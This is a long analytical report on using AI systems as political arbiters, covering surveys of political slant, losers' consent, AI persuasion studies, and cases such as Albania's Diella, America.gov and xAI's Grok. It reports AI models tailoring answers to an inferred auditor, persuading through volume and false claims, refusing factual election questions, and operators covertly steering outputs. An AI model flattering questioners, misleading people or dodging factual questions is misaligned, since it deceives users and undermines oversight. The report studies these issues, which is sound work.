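| *Washington Post*, 2026 | A short answer contains both sides | Gemini 3.1 Pro (both sides in 93% of answers) | GPT-5.5 (only the left in 80%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Opposite requests get equal help | Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) | Llama 4 (66%) |
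| Chalmers, 2026 | Texts take no stand and favour no party | GPT | Grok |

Some of the differences arise because the researchers tested different versions of the models, but the rankings could differ even if everyone tested the same ones. A model that writes equally good essays for either side on request, but gives only the left's arguments when asked what should be done, would get full marks from Anthropic and none from the *Post*. GPT's contrasting results in the table may have a similar explanation, since a demand for a 30-word verdict differs greatly from a request for an analysis. The political centre also varies between countries. GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment, and the *Post* counted this as left-leaning. In Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care, the same answer would hardly stand out.

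Gemini was the only model in the *Post*'s test to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. This made it more neutral by the *Post*'s definition, but many people would think its answer was worse.

A model may also adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the usual political questionnaires partly measure this adaptation. If a model treats the questioner as a left-leaning academic, it may shift its answers to suit that person. The same model could show a minister a different slant from the one researchers recorded.

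The results are most lopsided when a model has to choose. In October 2026 a research studio asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI says the test, which used its developer interface, does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair defence of a chatbot, which can usually lay out the arguments without picking a side, but an arbiter has to name a winner, so the forced choice is closer to its job than writing a balanced essay is.

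### If measured slant fell to zero

A simple instruction already removes much of the slant that readers notice. When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, Republicans in particular saw less bias. In Stray and colleagues' study, the gap between the two sides' approval of GPT-5.4 fell from 0.12 to 0.01 when it wrote a paragraph for each side. These results raise the question of what would follow if a future system showed no slant on any of these tests.

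A politically neutral AI system would be a better source of advice. People rarely ask Claude how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a sample of American conversations in which such requests made up about 0.01%. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often know little. A voter who follows such advice does so by choice, can ignore it next time, and doesn't bind anyone else's vote.

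The two neighbours in the minimum-wage example have made no such choice, and an arbiter's decision would bind them both. With 50 job losses, the town gains £1.425 million and loses £1 million. One neighbour gives the loss a weight of 1, and the other gives it a weight of 2. A system that favours neither might use the midpoint, 1.5. The loss then counts as £1.5 million, which is more than the gain, so the system rejects the rise.

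But the system could describe the same disagreement in terms of gains. One neighbour thinks a gained pound is worth as much as a lost one, and the other thinks it is worth half as much. The midpoint is 0.75, which makes the gain worth about £1.07 million. This exceeds the £1 million loss, so the system approves the rise. Both calculations treat the neighbours equally and neither leans left or right, but they lead to opposite decisions about the rise.

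Maximum equal approval is harder to apply to a policy decision than to the wording of an answer, because an answer can include both sides' arguments but a town can have only one minimum wage. The system could look for a compromise that both sides dislike equally, such as a smaller rise. Somebody would still have to decide that equal dislike matters more than other considerations, such as the needs of the lowest-paid.

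A defender of AI arbiters could reply that players accept a neutral referee without voting on each decision, but players agree to the rules before the match. A council could similarly vote to have the system split the difference when people disagree about how much weight to give losses, ideally before anyone knew whether this would help or hurt the rise. The system would then apply a rule that the town's elected representatives had chosen and could repeal. Evidence that it had no slant would be a good reason to trust it with the calculation. Without the council's vote, the neighbour who lost could accept that the system was impartial and still ask who had given it the right to choose a weight of 1.5.

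## Whether people accept decisions made with AI

Even if a council voted for an impartial rule and let an AI system apply it, the neighbour who lost the minimum-wage dispute might refuse to accept the result. His reaction matters more than the winner's, because winners have little reason to question a procedure that gave them what they wanted. Democracies depend on losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get the outcome they wanted to accept it as fair. Without it, employers who lost a vote on wages might pay workers off the books, and defeated parties might refuse to leave office.

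A survey that reports only average approval can hide a lack of losers' consent. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents get the wage policy they wanted. Under one procedure, 95% of the winners and 20% of the losers call the process fair. Under another, 75% of the winners and 50% of the losers do. Overall approval is 65% in both cases, but 320 of the 400 losers don't call the process fair under the first procedure, compared with 200 under the second.

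### AI as decision-maker and as adviser

People are more willing to accept AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker. In April 2019 Starke and Lünich asked 572 members of a German volunteer panel to read one of three accounts of how the European Union sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians negotiated it, as they do now. In the second, an AI system calculated the best division of the money, auditors checked the result, and two senior officials signed the budget. In the third, the AI system proposed a budget that politicians then debated and could change. Every participant saw the same budget.

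| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Politicians alone | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say (input) | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| The process was fair and appropriate (throughput) | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| The budget would meet its goals (output) | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| The decision is acceptable (output) | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

Participants rated AI alone lowest on every measure, but the effects were small. Expressed as correlations, the differences between AI alone and politicians alone ranged from 0.11 to 0.25, so the largest accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's answers. When politicians could change the AI's proposal, participants rated the process about as highly as the existing one, except that they thought citizens had less of a say.

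Humans signed the budget even in the version with AI alone, but this evidently reassured participants less than a debate that could change the figures. Participants also rated politicians poorly, giving them 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say, so people would be comparing an AI system with institutions that many already find remote. The panel was better educated than the German public, which may have affected the ratings.

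*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three British studies in which people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give advice, and they thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. In the minimum-wage example, they would probably be more comfortable with AI forecasting job losses than with AI deciding how much lost pay should count.

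A later German experiment found even less resistance to an AI adviser. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 people in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using data on geography and local acceptance of wind power. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A regional authority had the final say in both. The AI version scored slightly lower on input legitimacy, but the researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security did not detectably change this.

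Replacing a council of citizens with software may have made surprisingly little difference because many participants hardly noticed the replacement. When asked how large a part technology played, they gave an average of about 3.6 out of 5 for the AI version and 3.2 for the council version. The gap was wider in the budget study, where the equivalent scores were 4.16 and 2.11.

Surveys have found that only a minority of people favour using AI in political decisions. In a German survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, about 15% did. In a 2019 survey cited by Starke and Lünich, 25% of Europeans at least somewhat favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, with 43% in the Netherlands and 19% in Portugal. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot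 and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies from many fields and found that people tend to support AI more when it adds to human abilities than when it replaces human judgement. However, nearly 60% of those studies were surveys, and people's answers about an imagined system may be a poor guide to how they would react if a real one ruled against them.

### The AI penalty in deliberation

AI can put people off joining a discussion even when they would make the decision themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a citizens' discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and the other three to humans. People were less interested in joining when AI did the work, and they expected a worse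 discussion.

The researchers call this an AI penalty. It was about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness to take part and 0.22 for expected quality. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.15 would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 44th from the bottom. People would still join a citizens' assembly despite a penalty of this size, but the penalty varied with their views of AI. Those who saw AI as beneficial and low in risk showed little or no penalty, while sceptics showed a larger one.

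The penalty also depended on the task. Respondents were about as happy with AI fact-checkers as with human ones, but they disliked AI summarising, structuring and combining people's opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. Yet the people who used that system preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may explain the difference, because their respondents only read descriptions. They add that people invited to a discussion usually lack that experience too, so they decide whether to turn up based on first impressions.

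Suppose a town invites 1,000 residents to an AI-run discussion, and half of them are wary of AI. If 10% of the others accept but only 6% of the wary do, the discussion will have 50 people who are comfortable with AI and 30 who are wary, so the wary will make up 37.5% of participants instead of 50%. A survey of participants might then show high satisfaction partly because the people most likely to complain did not take part. Organisers could recruit extra sceptics, much as Farrell and colleagues proposed balancing members' opinions after Ireland's abortion assembly. They would still miss residents who refuse to deal with AI, even though the result would affect those residents too.

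### An experiment in which everyone lost

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied people who lose a vote by making sure that every participant lost. They asked 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had earlier spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions.

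About half of the participants also explored an interactive chart after voting. Each figure on it represented an interviewee, and an AI model had placed the figures by how strongly it predicted each person would support the proposal. The predictions matched interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time. Participants had to open three profiles from across the range of opinion, where they could read about people's experiences and hear recordings of them. Whichever way participants had voted, they then read on a final page that the majority had voted the other way.

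Among people who had not given an interview, those who explored the chart reported understanding the decision better (by 0.77 standard deviations) and trusting it more (by 0.71). They were also more willing to comply (by 0.34), though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Their support for the proposals did not detectably change. This matters because people who came to support the winning side would no longer count as losers. These participants still disagreed with the outcome but thought better of the process.

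People who had been interviewed felt more heard, by about half a standard deviation. But the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18, an estimated 0.53 less than it did for everyone else. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their story felt more invested and took the loss harder. An AI mediator might face the same difficulty when a group's statement goes against a member, because it asks every member to contribute.

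Participants in this experiment believed that a majority vote, not AI, had decided the outcome, and some accepted it for that reason. AI did not make the decision. In follow-up interviews, 22 participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions but not to make the final decision. One said they would respect the result but could still protest and write letters. An AI arbiter could also offer explanations and recordings, but it could not tell the losing side that most of their fellow citizens had voted the other way.

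The sample was small, and nobody's wages depended on the outcome. A worker who has just lost a real pay rise may care less about a stranger's life story. The study also did not separate the effects of the voices, the personal histories and the chart. Every participant lost, so there were no winners to compare them with.

Lünich and colleagues cite several studies in which people who disliked a court ruling regarded the court or judge as less legitimate. The evidence on machines is mixed. One study they cite found that human mistakes damaged legitimacy more than algorithmic ones, while other research found that people avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make a bad choice. Party loyalty could make an AI's decisions harder to accept. Both Democrats and Republicans told Westwood and colleagues that most LLMs leaned left, so a conservative who lost a dispute decided by an AI could blame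 the loss on bias.

### What acceptance proves

Fulay and colleagues fixed the results in advance and picked the profiles on the chart to match. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage therefore saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly supported it. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, but participants came to trust a vote whose result did not depend on their votes. Some suspected that the percentages were not real. One participant was reassured by hearing their own recording, which was genuine even though the result was fixed.

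People who trust a staged vote see it as legitimate even though it lacks democratic legitimacy. Similarly, a high approval rating would not show that a system met Estlund's requirement, which concerns what people could reasonably reject.

Acceptance still has practical value, since a government that most losers defy will need a great many police. It can also be evidence that a procedure is fair, because losers have more reason than anyone to look for faults. But their acceptance is good evidence only if they would have objected to an unfair decision. Let *a* be the chance that a loser accepts a fair decision and *b* the chance that she accepts an unfair one. Her acceptance changes the odds that the decision was fair as follows:

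odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *a* / *b*.

Suppose an observer thinks a decision is equally likely to be fair or unfair. If losers accept 80% of fair decisions and 20% of unfair ones, one loser's acceptance raises the probability that the decision is fair to 80%. Now suppose the arbiter also writes very persuasive explanations, and losers accept 90% of fair decisions and 85% of unfair ones. Average acceptance rises from 50% to 87.5%, but one loser's acceptance now raises the probability of fairness to only about 51%. Asking more losers would not help much if they had all read the same explanation, because what misled one could easily mislead the rest.

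### Consent and a persuasive arbiter

An arbiter that gives reasons will persuade some of the people it rules against, and it should. Judges write opinions partly for the side that lost. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply if people can't tell good reasons from bad ones, and there is evidence that they often can't when they talk to an AI system.

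*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of these, someone rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people initially opposed, 48% supported the proposal after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

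The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in its effect, but the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the formula, *b* could come close to *a*.

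*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. In discussions with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory, models with permission to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more, when it had argued for the conspiracy theory than when it had argued against it. Trust in an arbiter could therefore rise because it had misled people. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, but an arbiter can also mislead by choosing which accurate facts to mention.

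People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI system's position was fixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports more hopeful results from experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and less hostile to those who held it, when they thought the message came from AI.

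Both reactions could help an arbiter calm a dispute. But if a café owner stops arguing about a minimum wage because she thinks the system cannot change its answer, she may have given up rather than agreed that the answer is fair.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) conclude in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments probably overstate the threat of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to eight weeks with either an ordinary chatbot or one that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The secretly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by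 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in real politics.

This is less reassuring about an arbiter than about an ordinary chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never discuss the minimum wage with it, but an employer has to find out what the arbiter decided about it and will probably want to know why. If the system answers questions about its ruling, the exchange will be more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints. These experiments measured opinions on policies, not acceptance of decisions, so the size of the effect on losers' consent is still a guess.

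Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An employer whom the arbiter persuaded in April could be just as opposed to the higher wage by the following January as he was at first, while still paying it. If he had accepted the ruling only because he agreed with it, he might then stop accepting it. His consent would be more likely to last if he had always disagreed but thought the procedure fair. Researchers who want to measure losers' consent should therefore ask about the procedure separately from the policy, and ask again months later.

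Designers can make acceptance a better indication of whether a ruling is fair by making the arbiter less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 British policy proposals and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its estimated effect on every one, while a simpler label did little. An arbiter's explanation could carry a similar warning that its purpose is to defend the decision. The explanation could also be kept short and published with a reply from the losing side. Fewer losers would probably accept the ruling under these conditions, but the remaining acceptance would be better evidence of its fairness.

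Researchers could also estimate *b* directly by giving some participants a ruling with a deliberate flaw, such as a forecast that leaves out half the job losses. If losers accept the flawed ruling as readily as a sound one, their acceptance is no evidence that the forecast is right. A choice of values needs a different test, because there is no agreed correct weight to depart from. Researchers could ask the system to defend a weight of 1.2 to one group of losers and 1.8 to a similar group. In the minimum-wage example with 50 job losses, the system would approve the rise at the lower weight and reject it at the higher one. If both groups consented equally, their consent would be no reason to prefer either decision.

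## Who controls the AI and who answers for it

Somebody owns an AI arbiter's software, writes its instructions and decides which questions it may answer. Supporters often describe AI arbiters as outside politics because software has no party, donors or relatives seeking contracts, but the people who control the software can still influence its rulings. An operator could plant a flaw in a ruling, as researchers can do to test whether the losing side notices, but for worse reasons. Recent cases in Albania and the United States give some idea of what the people in control can do.

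### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a chatbot, to his cabinet. He said it would make every decision on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, and that this would make them "100% corruption-free", The Journal reports. The promise was appealing because a machine cannot benefit from a bribe, and Albania is under pressure to reduce corruption and hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

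Diella has done much less than that. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for documents and services. Soon after its promotion it addressed parliament by video, though Dawn reports that it was unclear who had written the speech. By August 2026 Rama was saying Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Abc News (Albania)'s *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports that in October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would begin using AI that autumn. An undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the target as autumn of the following year. In November Diella presented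 a reform of central purchasing in another video. None of these reports describes it awarding a contract.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to the prime minister, according to Anliker, a journalist for a Swiss newspaper. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, adds that Diella also uses OpenAI's technology. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They had indicted nobody by August 2026, and none of the suspect contracts was for Diella's development. Still, a *New York Times* article that Alfapress republished in translation raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption.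 Dr Hoxhaj, whom the newspaper interviewed, said that only time would tell, but took some comfort from the government's decision not to interfere in the investigation.

A dishonest official might be able to rig a decision without touching the program, by choosing the weights it applies. Suppose two companies bid for a road contract. Company A asks for €10 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €12 million and scores 90. A common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets about 83. If price counts for 70% and quality for 30%, A wins by 91 to 85. If price counts for only 40%, B wins by 87 to 82. The winner changes when the weight on price passes roughly 55%. The program would calculate the totals correctly in either case, but an official who knew the bidders in advance could set the weights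 to favour one of them. Software could still make some fraud harder, for example by applying the published weights to every bid and recording any late change to them.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that concern the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

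The court said that the use of AI cannot change the legal order that governs public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the court's announcement in full.

The court explained why it could not review the decrees. It can review general rules, but this wording legally affected only the prime minister and created no new powers. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the MPs were not a party to such a dispute and none directly harmed them. It can check whether someone is eligible for office, but Diella held no office.

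The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program that officials use to process data in tenders, with no legal capacity or rights. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional.

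Rama had presented Diella as a minister who would take tenders out of politicians' hands, but the arrangement survived in court partly because Diella was not a minister. In the court's view, people keep the power and must answer for how they use it. Rama accepted this when he gave Diella the floor in parliament and said that the decree had made Diella part of his own responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

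The principle's practical effect is uncertain, because it was not the reason the MPs lost and the court did not examine any tender. It would matter most if a losing bidder complained that an official had simply signed whatever Diella proposed. Judges would then have to decide how much an official must check before a signature counts as a human decision, and the announcement contains no test for this. They would find little help in other Albanian law. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian non-governmental organisations, found that the country's rules on AI gave technical guidance but contained no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or accountability.

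### Neutrality rules in the United States

The US government has tried to use its purchasing power to influence the politics of AI. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, which means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its output unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Under guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025, agencies must write the principles into contracts, obtain basic documents about each model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Vendors do not normally have to disclose a model's inner workings. A vendor that fails to fix a violation may have to pay for the removal of its system.

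A government has good reason to refuse software with a hidden political slant. But the order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president campaigned against, so a company that wants to keep its federal contracts has more reason to worry about a slant to the left than one to the right. The order applies only to what agencies buy, but a company that sells one model to everybody may find it easiest to change that model for all its customers.

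In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim at truthful answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards ideological goals may be deceiving them. This would apply even if the company was trying to obey a state law, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, whose original version gave companies a broad duty to avoid output that might affect different groups unequally. It fears that a company might meet such a duty by distorting its answers to factual questions.

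Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) replies that a deception case requires a false statement that matters to the buyer, and that the FTC offers no evidence of what consumers expect. It also cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said in 2024 that governments may not decide the right balance of private expression. A former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" so companies would know which ideologies to support.

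Techdirt is openly hostile to the FTC's chairman, and the FTC's draft is narrower than Techdirt's headline suggests. The draft concerns hidden steering, and a company could avoid trouble by telling users clearly what its model is for. But someone must still decide which answers count as distorted, and since *Trump v. Slaughter*, which began with the dismissal of an FTC commissioner, the president can remove the people who would decide. The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not said whether or when it would issue a final version.

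### America.gov

The US government also has its own chatbot. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. When someone asked that day about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, it replied that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. Democratic politicians soon shared its answers. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it does not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

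Nobody has publicly established why. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and reporters could not tell whether officials had changed the settings. The timing would fit either an order to protect the president or a cautious rule meant to keep a government website out of an argument about elections five weeks before the midterms. On the same day, the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, which is weak evidence against a general order to protect him.

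Chance is another possible explanation, but outsiders could test for that by repeating the question. If the chatbot refused at random half the time, it would refuse ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. Outsiders could therefore learn that the system had changed, but not who had changed it or why.

The refusal contained nothing false, but a voter who asked on 30 September learned less than one who had asked the day before, and could not tell from the reply that the answer had changed. The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the government's own demand that the models it buys answer factual questions truthfully.

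### Grok's changed instructions

xAI has said more about its changes to Grok, usually after something went wrong. In May 2025 the chatbot began bringing up violence against white South Africans in conversations about other subjects. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and had got round the company's review process. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the answers around the clock.

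Publication helped outsiders connect xAI's July instruction about media bias with the rightward shift that users noticed. But on 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to code that fed instructions to the chatbot, separate from the underlying model. The change had been active for 16 hours. By the company's account, nobody had told Grok to praise Hitler. Its engineers ran experiments and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

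Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before it answered a contested question. According to xAI, the model's reasoning was that it had no opinions of its own but had been built by xAI, so it should look up what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction against this. An AI arbiter that did the same could favour its owner even if the owner had never asked it to. Outsiders cannot check most of xAI's explanations, though a company would have little reason to invent explanations that embarrass it.

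### Governments' influence on other people's chatbots

Governments may affect the answers of chatbots they neither own nor regulate. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The board posed as a user in Australia and made seven kinds of request in English, including requests for a critical pamphlet, a limerick and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, where the law punishes such criticism. Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Thailand's king or China's leader, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*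 (2026).

The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that models might have absorbed a bias from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. A study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the first explanation more plausible. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, but they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. A state that censors its newspapers to control its own citizens may therefore change what a chatbot tells a student in Brisbane, without anyone planning it.

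### How a general instruction can decide a dispute

An instruction can change an arbiter's ruling on the minimum wage without mentioning wages. Suppose the council's system finds five studies of the proposed rise, which forecast 20, 30, 50, 80 and 90 job losses. The average is 54, and at that figure the two neighbours disagree about the rise. If the operator tells the system to ignore research that employers' groups paid for, and those are the two studies with the highest forecasts, the average falls to about 33 and both neighbours support the rise. If the operator instead excludes research that trade unions paid for, and those are the two with the lowest forecasts, the average climbs to about 73 and both oppose it.

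Either instruction sounds like ordinary scientific caution, and a reviewer could approve it without knowing which way it would push the result. The operator might not know either. An operator who did know and wanted to keep wages down could also leave the system's handling of evidence unchanged and put wage disputes on a list of questions the system may not answer, which would keep the existing rate in force.

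### Published instructions and outside audits

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends that operators publish their rules, log changes to them and give reasons that ordinary people can follow. An opponent of the wage rise could then see that the system had excluded the employers' studies and dispute that choice. But a published prompt is useful only if the system runs on it, and the change that affected Grok for 16 hours came through other code.

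A government could guard against secret changes to a model by running a fixed copy and publishing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters even one number in it. An auditor with access to the machine could check that the fingerprint still matched and rerun old cases to see whether the results were the same. These checks would not reveal a political leaning the model had from the start. Someone would also have to give the model new evidence, and that person could leave some of it out.

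Auditors can look for a leaning without knowing where it came from, by asking the AI many questions and examining the answers. But a quick test at one random moment in a year would have only about a 0.2% chance of catching a change that lasted 16 hours. Constant testing is more likely to catch a brief change, but it can still miss one that affects few questions. If an instruction affects one question in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 63% chance of including an affected one, and raising that chance to 95% takes 3,000 questions. The auditor must then recognise that the answer is wrong.

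Auditors also need someone to give them access to an AI's records. The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But AKSHI controls the system, as Koha reports, so an auditor would have to get the records from an agency that answers to the prime minister.

### Appeals to a person and competing systems

Someone who loses because of a bad instruction needs a remedy as well as proof that it was bad, so Abiri also asks for impartial review that can correct both the rule and the individual result. An appeal works only if people know that they have lost something and the law lets them complain. A voter who gets no answer from America.gov has no decision to appeal, and the Albanian MPs failed partly because they lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of government. The reviewer must also be independent of the operator, so a company that suspects AKSHI of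 rigging a tender needs to be able to complain to another body.

Using several companies' systems would reduce the power of any one owner. If each of three systems gets 10% of factual questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. But the Oversight Board's results suggest that models from different companies can share a failing. If all three systems are wrong together on 8% of questions, and make the rest of their errors independently, the majority will be wrong about 8.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 10% for one system. Rules such as the federal purchasing order could make the systems more alike by giving every vendor the same reason to adjust its model.

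On questions of value, whoever picks the systems can pick the result, even if all the systems come from honest companies. With 50 job losses, the critical weight on lost pay is 1.425, so three systems that use weights of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8 would approve the rise by two votes to one. Replacing the system that uses 1.3 with one that uses 1.6 would make the panel reject the rise.

Abiri argues that good procedures alone cannot give a company public authority. Meta's Oversight Board publishes reasoned decisions, as a court does, which may make Meta's moderation less arbitrary but does not justify Meta having so much power over what people can say. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, but his point also applies to democratic legitimacy. He would leave the important rules to institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them, and give the public ways to challenge and change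 those rules.

If an AI arbitrated disputes over the minimum wage, the institution in charge of it would presumably be a parliament. Parliament could vote on the AI's instructions and hold a minister responsible for the results. This deals with the company's lack of authority, but it gives more control to the governing party, which has its own reasons to want particular answers. Parliament could require the opposition's agreement to any change, which would stop a prime minister from rewriting the instructions alone. But the opposition could then keep a bad instruction in force for as long as it was useful to them.
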